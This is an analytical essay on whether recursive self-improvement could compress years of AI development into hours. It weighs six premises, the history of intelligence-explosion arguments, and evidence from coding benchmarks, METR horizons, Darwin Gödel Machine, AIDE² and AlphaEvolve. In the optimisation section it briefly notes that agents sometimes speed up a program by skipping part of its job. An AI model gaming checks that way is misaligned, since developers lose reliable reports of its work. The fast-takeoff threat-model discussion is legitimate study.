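# Recursive self-improvement of AI code: could an AI that debugs and optimises programs compress years of development into hours?

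## The argument, its premises and its origins

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A common argument for expecting this to happen, and to happen very fast, starts from the fact that AI systems run on computer code. AI systems can already debug programs (find and fix faults) and optimise them (make them do the same job with less time, memory or computing power). A system that was skilled enough could debug and optimise its own code. Since machines work much faster than people, development that takes human programmers years could then take hours or minutes.

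The conclusion can be expressed as a number, which makes it easier to examine than most claims about the future of AI. The human-speed baseline is the calendar time that human developers would need for a given amount of progress. The speed-up factor is that baseline divided by the time the AI takes. A year of development done in one hour is a factor of 8,760, the number of hours in a year, while five years done in five months is a factor of 12. The two are easy to confuse because a factor of 12 would already transform the industry, but it is several hundred times too small to compress years into hours.

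To get from "AI can fix code" to "hours", six things have to be true:

1. The AI can debug and optimise programs as well as its developers can.
2. What makes the AI capable lies in code that it can improve in this way.
3. The AI works so much faster than people that the human calendar no longer applies.
4. Compute (computing power, counted as chips or operations), experiments and training runs do not hold the pace down.
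5. Testing and review do not hold it down either.
6. Each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger, for long enough to matter.

The short version of the argument includes only the first and third premises and leaves the rest as unstated assumptions. Whether those assumptions are reasonable depends a good deal on what "its own code" means.

### The parts of an AI system

A chatbot or a coding agent has several parts. The central part is a neural network, and most of what it can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. A training run sets these numbers without anyone writing them by hand. In this long computation, a program (the training code) shows the network huge amounts of data, measures how far its output is from the wanted output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. Developers build a harness around the finished network. This is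 an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it lets a coding agent open a file, run a test and see the result. Other ordinary code does the arithmetic of running the network, and the whole system needs chips.

So an AI editing its own code has several programs it can read and change in the usual way, plus a mass of numbers it cannot usefully read line by line. An edit to the harness takes effect the next time the system starts, but an edit to the training code does not improve the model's ability until somebody runs the training again.

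The people who build these systems work on all of the parts. They write and debug training code, where the most troublesome bugs leave the finished model slightly worse without crashing anything. They collect and filter data, and rewrite low-level routines so that expensive chips sit idle less often. They try out ideas for better training methods on small models, then judge whether the benefit would hold in a large one. They monitor long runs because hardware fails, test what finished models can do and whether they are fit to release, and review each other's changes before accepting them. Nearly all of this work involves debugging and optimising, as well as waiting for chips to come free, experiments to end and colleagues to review changes.

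### What each premise adds

If the first premise is false, people must still find the faults that the AI misses. The AI is then a good tool that speeds up its users by an amount that depends on how much of their work it covers. If the second is false, the AI can clean up the programs around its weights but cannot change the source of its own ability. The result is the same AI at a lower running cost. That could be worth a great deal of money, and a company could spend the saving on running more copies, but it is a one-off saving, and the amount of waste to remove is finite.

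If instead the AI can do the whole job, but only at the pace of the people it replaces, development becomes automatic and stays slow. Running many copies in parallel would help, but as with hiring more people, the gain would be less than proportional because some steps have to follow others.

The argument needs its fourth premise because some steps consist of waiting for a machine. If the AI rewrites its training code in ten minutes but the next training run takes two months, it can complete at most six rounds a year, and the argument then supports only compressing years into months. Testing and review can limit the pace in the same way, although a developer can skip them and still have a new model, which isn't possible with the training run. Without the fifth premise, the AI must either progress more slowly or skip the tests and make changes within minutes without knowing which of them are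 improvements.

An AI with a fixed 8,760-fold advantage in speed and no delays would do a year's work in an hour even if the sixth premise failed and no round ever helped the next. But an AI that never gets better at the work will find only the improvements that a programmer of its ability can find, and those diminish. If the first round makes the system 20% better and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the whole series, continued forever, leaves the system about 46% better than it began, no matter how quickly the rounds are finished. However, a strong sixth premise can make up for a weak third one. An AI that starts at human pace and doubles its own speed thirteen times ends up 8,192 times faster.

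The short version of the argument combines three claims that require different premises. The claim that AI can improve AI requires only modest forms of the first two. The claim that AI speeds up progress also requires some advantage in speed, but it can be true even if the work involves a lot of waiting. The claim that AI compresses years into hours requires all six premises, and the fourth and fifth must hold almost without exception. If each year's worth of progress includes even one unavoidable week of waiting, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 52, even if everything else happens instantly.

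### Improving once and improving recursively

A compiler can improve itself, but only once. Compilers translate the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out, and a good one makes the result run fast. Programmers can feed a compiler its own source code and get back a faster compiler. If they then feed the same source code to the faster compiler, they get the same program again. The new compiler works more quickly but is no better at making other programs fast, so the self-improvement is not recursive.

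Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the kinds of self-improving software and the limits that computation places on them. He described three levels, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* to sort today's systems. The lowest level is self-modification, as in a computer virus that keeps altering its own code without getting better at anything. At the second level, which Yampolskiy called weak recursive self-improvement, a system raises its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. An example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a neural network. The third, strong level requires the system to improve its capacity to improve. Only this level fits the definition of recursive self-improvement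 given at the start and supplies the sixth premise.

Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current self-improving AI at the weak level. Some systems change only their instructions, while others accumulate memories or skills, adjust weights, or rewrite the code of their own harness. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, but the gains stop after a few rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own harness code but still relies on human-designed tests to determine whether an edit helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

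That verdict deserves weight, but it covers loops that a system runs on its own. Developers also run a recursive loop when they use one model to help build a better one, then use the better one to help build the next. Such a loop can accelerate until the people in it become its slowest part. It is therefore relevant to whether AI speeds up progress, but has rather little bearing on whether AI could compress years of development into hours.

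### Where the argument came from

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Zhang and colleagues recount that in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to ask how a machine might build other machines. He proposed a critical level of complexity below which a machine can make only machines simpler than itself, and above which the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", though he didn't say how long. Muehlhauser (2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

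The most widely cited version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument takes up about two sentences, and most of the monograph concerns memory, meaning and artificial neural networks.

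In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce new brains more easily by having children. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He believed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

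Good said less about speed than his reputation suggests. He expected computers to send out pulses about a million times as fast as the brain, but he used the figure to consider whether an ultraintelligent machine would have to do many things in parallel. He never used it to estimate how long the intelligence explosion would take. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. He put the cost of simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron, or about a hundred billion dollars. If somebody has to pay for and build each generation, then the generation time (the time from the current system to a working better one) includes the building, however fast the designer thinks. Good did not discuss this. Nor did he ask whether better machines might be harder to improve, although his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably"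 follow depends on the answer.

Good's machine designs a successor. The idea of a program that works on itself appears more clearly a year later, in an article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, in Scientific American, reprints a passage from it. Minsky wrote that such a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own way of solving problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not meet both conditions, though the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

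Minsky's two conditions are still sound. The first is close to the second premise, since a program that does not understand where its ability comes from cannot work on it directly. The second condition concerns testing, since a change counts as an improvement only if there is a way to determine that it is one. But Minsky does not specify how fast "rapid" is, and in the reprinted passage he gives no limit on the process once both conditions hold. This was perhaps natural in 1966, because he was thinking of programs that people wrote by hand, where an edit takes effect the next time the program runs, without months of training first.

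The timescale of hours came into the argument with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for making advanced AI benefit people. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Later usage of the term is narrower. *Seed AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, describes a system of perhaps minimal intelligence that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This is very close to the argument about an AI that debugs and optimises programs.

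Yudkowsky's book first presents the timescale of hours as a safety margin. He compared it to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious income forecast assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious design assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster of AI would assume "months or years" for the passage beyond human ability, while someone designing a safe AI should assume "weeks or hours to superintelligence". A few pages later, Yudkowsky added that he considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely scenario as well as the cautious one.

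His reasons were that the AI could improve itself, that improvements would build on each other, that it could add hardware, and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. These are reasons to expect gains that are large and quick by human standards, but they do not by themselves show that the gains would take hours rather than months. He referred readers to a companion work for the theory behind them. The economist Robin Hanson later disputed the whole picture with him at length, in exchanges that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, concedes that nobody had yet formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

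The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the timescales their standard names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to an intelligence far beyond all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he acknowledged that such an abrupt change would be unprecedented.

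Bostrom argued for more of the premises than his predecessors had. He treated the pace of improvement as increasing with the effort going into a system and decreasing with the system's resistance to improvement, and he looked for reasons why resistance might be low near the human level. A project could buy more computers. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Language models have since absorbed much of the written record on the way to human-level ability, so that source of improvement is no longer in reserve. Bostrom also admitted that it was unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI, and the second and sixth premises depend on how hard that is.

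Bostrom's worked example is a moderate takeoff on his own scale. He supposed that human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and that the system then begins to contribute as much to its own improvement as people do. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. At the old pace that would take about 15 years, so progress over the whole period is roughly 10 times faster. Doubling times fall to hours only at the very end, when the tenth doubling takes less than a day. This result depends on the assumptions that the system becomes easier to improve as it gets more capable, and that no physical limit or delay intervenes before then.

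## How well AI debugs and optimises programs

The first premise is that an AI can debug and optimise programs as well as its developers. Researchers have measured this more than any of the other five premises because both skills are unusually easy to test.

### The two procedures

A coding agent debugs much as a careful programmer does. It first reproduces the fault by finding an input or command that reliably triggers it. The error message often gives the file and line where the program stopped, so the agent reads the surrounding code and forms a guess about the cause. It checks the guess by inspecting the program as it runs, perhaps by printing the value of a variable, or by changing only one setting. Then it edits the code and reruns the tests, including those that passed before, since a repair can break something elsewhere. If a test still fails, the harness feeds the new error message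 back to the model and the agent makes another guess.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

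Optimising begins with measurement, because a small part of a program often takes up most of its running time. The agent rewrites that part, for example so that it stops computing the same result twice. The agent then checks that the output is unchanged, times the new version, keeps it if it is faster, and measures again to find the next slow part. Checking the output is essential because agents sometimes speed up a program by leaving out part of its job.

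Both procedures suit AI because a test or a stopwatch gives a result automatically in seconds or minutes, so an agent can make many wrong guesses and still succeed. The same feedback helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires an easy way to tell success from failure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. This makes the first premise harder to judge, because the skills that are easiest to test are also the ones that AI companies have trained hardest, and high scores may not carry over to the rest of a developer's job.

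### Repairing known faults

SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, tests debugging on real faults that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write the fix. Hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code, then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. According to Anthropic, models went within two years from scores in the low single digits to saturation, where a benchmark has almost no room left for improvement. One of the benchmark's creators, writing in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, put the top score at 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that engineers had checked.

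OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and gave up on it in February 2026, for reasons set out in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail unless the model happened to choose that name. Such flaws make models look less capable than they are. But OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. The models had evidently been trained on this material, which inflates their scores.

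OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

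The exact scores are therefore no longer a good guide to which model is better. Memory probably does not explain most of the rise, though, since the models of 2023 had also learned from public code and solved almost none of these problems. The more important limitation is that most problems in SWE-bench's Verified set would take an engineer less than an hour, as Epoch AI points out, and somebody has already noticed the fault, described it and written a test that detects it. Newer benchmarks are more demanding. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes three of them, including DeepSWE, in which agents have to add features to programs and the problems are harder to diagnose and need more code.

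### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon as its main measure of how long a task an AI can handle. The time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The result measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

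*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the longest horizon in March 2025 was about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

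The individual time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Few tasks in METR's earlier collection were long enough to challenge the newest models. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The human times are also uncertain, because some are based on very few attempts or on guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

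Tenfold increases in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found almost no difference between those that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the early part of the trend less impressive. Progress since March 2025 is less affected, because difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time on tasks longer than half an hour.

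The people in METR's comparison are skilled but new to the project. METR likens them to a new employee or a freelance contractor, and says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. A programmer who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "27-hour" task in far less time. The first premise compares the AI with its own developers, who have that kind of experience with their code.

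### What success half the time means

A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest varied between attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time, but repeated attempts don't help with the tasks that the model always fails.

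Trying again also depends on somebody noticing the failure. METR has a way of scoring every task, whereas a developer with a new problem may have only a few tests, some of which the agent wrote. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if its mistakes crash the program, because the developer can throw those results away. But when nothing reveals a mistake, the developer can't tell the good results from the bad. The quiet bugs in training code go unnoticed in this way, and an AI improving itself would build its next version on top of them.

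Small error rates add up quickly when an AI makes many changes to a program. Suppose one round of improvement consists of 100 changes, and a single undetected error in any of them spoils the result. An agent that gets each change right 99% of the time will get the whole round right only 37% of the time. To succeed in nine rounds out of ten, it would need to get about 99.9% of the changes right.

METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. GPT-5's horizon already drops from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability to 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). But METR has found very similar trends at both levels, and it expects the horizon at higher levels to grow in a similar way. If so, AI will eventually do long tasks reliably, but later than the headline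 figures suggest.

Human programmers also miss errors, so the first premise doesn't require AI to be perfect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records of how people performed on its tasks to estimate the longest tasks that a model completes more reliably than they did. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. I think this comparison with people is fairer in principle, but it is weakened by the fact that METR's participants were new to the code they were working on.

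### Making programs faster

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test on each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

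This test is the closest of all these to the argument about self-improvement, because training code is one of the things an AI would have to improve. Anthropic warns that the factor of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a real-world speed-up in training. Specialists have already spent years improving a company's main training code, so it contains much less waste. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all started from the same code. The human comparison shows that Claude now speeds up the code far more than a skilled person does in a working day, but it doesn't show how far that person would get in a month.

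Kinniment and colleagues also found that, in their tests, models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. AlgoTune, a benchmark from the SWE-bench team, scores models on how much they speed up numerical programs.

OpenAI's internal results are weaker. Its agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Inference code is ordinary code that people write and tune by hand, and an AI trying to make itself cheaper or faster would probably start there. For the first premise, that failure rate deserves more weight than a high score on a small program with a fixed goal.

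### Unclear goals and large codebases

Benchmark tasks have a clear goal and a way to score the result, but much of a developer's work has neither. For example, a colleague may report that something "feels slow", or the obvious fix may break undocumented behaviour that another team relies on. METR calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the work as a whole rather than only what a program could check.

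Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI without human help, according to Udinmwen. That would put their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made a similar comparison at 80% success and found that horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than measuring them directly, and some of the tasks that employees hand to an agent may be impossible for anyone. Those problems could shrink the gap between benchmarks and company work a good deal, but they would have to be very large to close it.

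In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capability index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Anthropic's figures are more favourable. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and engineers choose the tasks, presumably with some idea of what Claude can do.

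Large, unfamiliar codebases are a weaker reason to doubt AI debugging than they used to be. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Mythos Preview also found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in widely used software within weeks. In both cases the AI was looking for many faults of a known type, so its success is only modest evidence that it could redesign an old system.

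### Choosing what to work on

Developers also decide which fault matters, which experiment to run next and when to give up on an idea. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then gave various Claude models only the part of the session before the detour and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

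These percentages do not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because all 129 moments were selected for the researcher having chosen badly. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. The models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choice in only about 20% of those.

That second sample is biased against the models, since a strong move is hard to beat and a suggestion that doesn't beat it may still be as good. The true rate over a normal day's work lies between the rates for the two samples and depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they made nine strong moves for every detour, a model with these scores would do better than they did about a quarter of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the different models were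 tested on the same moments.

AI seems to be worse at larger choices. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI researchers used agents more at every stage of their work between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning. In September the company said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

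Anthropic argues that AI's lack of research judgement may matter less than it seems, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suggests that AI could eventually acquire research judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked. Both points are reasonable. The first is a good argument that AI can speed up progress while people keep choosing the direction, but a much weaker argument for compressing years into hours. If a year of development took one hour, a speedup of 8,760 times, people would have that hour to make all the decisions they now spread over a year.

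## Whether an AI's ability lies in code it can rewrite

The self-compiling compiler mentioned earlier is a simple test case for the second premise. Suppose an older compiler, which does no optimising, produces the first working copy. That copy is slow and takes 60 seconds to translate its own source code into a second copy, which does the same job in 50 seconds. When the second copy translates the source code again, it produces a program identical to itself.

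The gain stops because an optimising compiler must not change what a program does. The compiler's source code contains a fixed list of optimisation methods, and both copies apply that list to the same code. A third, faster copy would need a better method on the list, and neither copy can add one because the compiler was not designed to invent methods.

Some compilers can gain a little more. Yampolskiy suggests that a program of this type might gain 20% from the first pass and 3% from the second, before the gains shrink to nothing. This can happen if the compiler runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation it knows, because a faster copy then gets through more of them. Yudkowsky worked through such a case in his debate with Hanson. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, it does 20% more optimising in the same time, so the next copy is 24% faster than the original. The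 one after that is 24.8% faster, and no later copy passes 25%.

### Running faster and becoming more able

Like a compiler, an AI that optimises its own programs without changing what they do can make itself faster. The gains compound only if a rewrite improves how it searches for improvements. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction. He counts engineering a faster type of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory. He expects the important gains to come from new algorithms.

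Unlike a compiler, a language model can turn extra speed into better answers, by reasoning for longer or by attempting a problem several times and picking the best result. But the gains are small for the computation required. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computation while a model is answering. The best of them scored 7.1 percentage points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and needed about 20 times the computing power. At that rate, an AI that rewrote its code to run on a twentieth of the computing power could use the whole saving to think harder and get about seven more questions in a hundred right.

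### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, was an early program that could rewrite its own methods. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics proposed new ones and could work on any rule in the system, including themselves. In this way EURISKO went from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to extremes. By Lenat's account, most of the intellectual effort went into finding a notation in which rules could change each other and usually still work. EURISKO designed electronic circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before.

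Unlike a compiler, EURISKO could change the rules it used to change its rules. It still stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements, even with Lenat helping to prune its heuristics.

Yudkowsky argues that EURISKO failed because it changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, and so searched a vast space of possible rules very slowly. It lacked what he calls insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person go straight to the promising changes. Lenat had his own theory of the failure, which led him to Cyc, a project to supply a computer with knowledge piece by piece. On both accounts, EURISKO lacked knowledge, not access to its own code. Today's systems start with a language model that has learned a great deal about programming, so EURISKO's failure is only weak evidence about them. It does show that permission to rewrite everything is not enough to start a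 self-sustaining process.

### The harness

The harness is the easiest part of a modern AI system to rewrite because a change takes effect at the next restart. However, it can take hours to find out whether the change helped.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a simple coding agent made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting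 agent then attempts 10 benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it attempted, compared with 20% for the original agent, and performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people. It could view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single passage of text, and make several attempts at a problem before a model chose the best one.

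The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so all of this gain came from code that the agent could rewrite. The researchers then put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both harnesses. It solved 19% of the problems in the original harness, no better than the older model had done there, and 59.5% in the rewritten one. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least when the starting harness is this crude.

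In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with a stripped-down agent but compared the result with a strong one. Their company, Weco, had spent two years developing an agent that does AI research by writing code, running it and building on what works. In their system, AIDE², this production agent repeatedly rewrites the stripped-down one. Each rewritten agent gets a fixed budget for a set of research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's prompts. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best score so far on data the rewritten agent never sees.

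AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and kept seven. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the production agent's 0.749. Two other runs made progress but kept only two and four rewrites.

The gains mostly carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent clearly beat the production agent on programming-contest problems, with 1,790 points against 1,511, and on tuning a weather-forecasting model. It was slightly ahead on machine learning competitions and level on a set of research tasks. Some of the gain came from shortening the prompts. The original agent pasted in the full history of its attempts, while the final one used a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts. The final agent also spread its attempts over five strategies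 instead of always refining the current best solution. Another addition, a rule against picking solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution was picked.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested how far a good harness can make up for a weaker model. On the programming-contest problems, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the rewritten harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. But on the machine learning competitions, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5. A harness helps a model use the ability it already has, so the gain from a better harness depends on how much of that ability was unused. Once the model is using all of it, further gains have to come from something other than the harness.

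AI is also worse at writing instructions for itself than at editing code. Many agents keep a library of "skills", which are written procedures, often with code attached, that they load when needed. Chen and colleagues report that skills written by people raised success rates on the SkillsBench benchmark by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Several groups are working on this weakness, and it may not last.

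### The code that runs the chips

The code below the harness makes the chips do the model's arithmetic. It is built from kernels, small routines that each do one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A faster kernel lowers the cost of running or training a model as soon as engineers install it. But it has to give the same results as the old one, apart perhaps from rounding, so rewriting kernels is the same kind of optimisation that a compiler does.

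Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improved some of the code behind Google's own AI. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains the method. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The process then repeats with the new population. The language models are versions of Google's Gemini, and one of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a kernel used to train Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training.

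AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5%. An AI can go on to optimise other kernels, but each accounts for a limited share of the total, and Google's specialists had already tuned the important ones.

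AlphaEvolve's other results at Google are similar. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and is worth a lot of money at Google's size. It also sped up one version of a widely used kernel called FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, and simplified a circuit in a future Google chip, which will help only once the chip is built.

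Google DeepMind measured how much time and computing power AlphaEvolve saved, but not whether the next Gemini was better at finding such savings. There is little reason to expect that it was, because a faster kernel leads to much the same model a little sooner. The company could use the savings to train a slightly larger model, but 1% more training makes very little difference to ability. AlphaEvolve probably did more to speed up development by saving people's time. Google DeepMind says it cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

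### Training code and training data

An AI can rewrite its training code in two ways. It can make the existing training method run faster, as AlphaEvolve did, or find a better method that produces a more able model from the same data and chips. A better method avoids the compiler's trap, because the more able model might find a still better one. Training code is the strongest case for the second premise, because people write the code that produces the weights, and an AI that can program can work on it.

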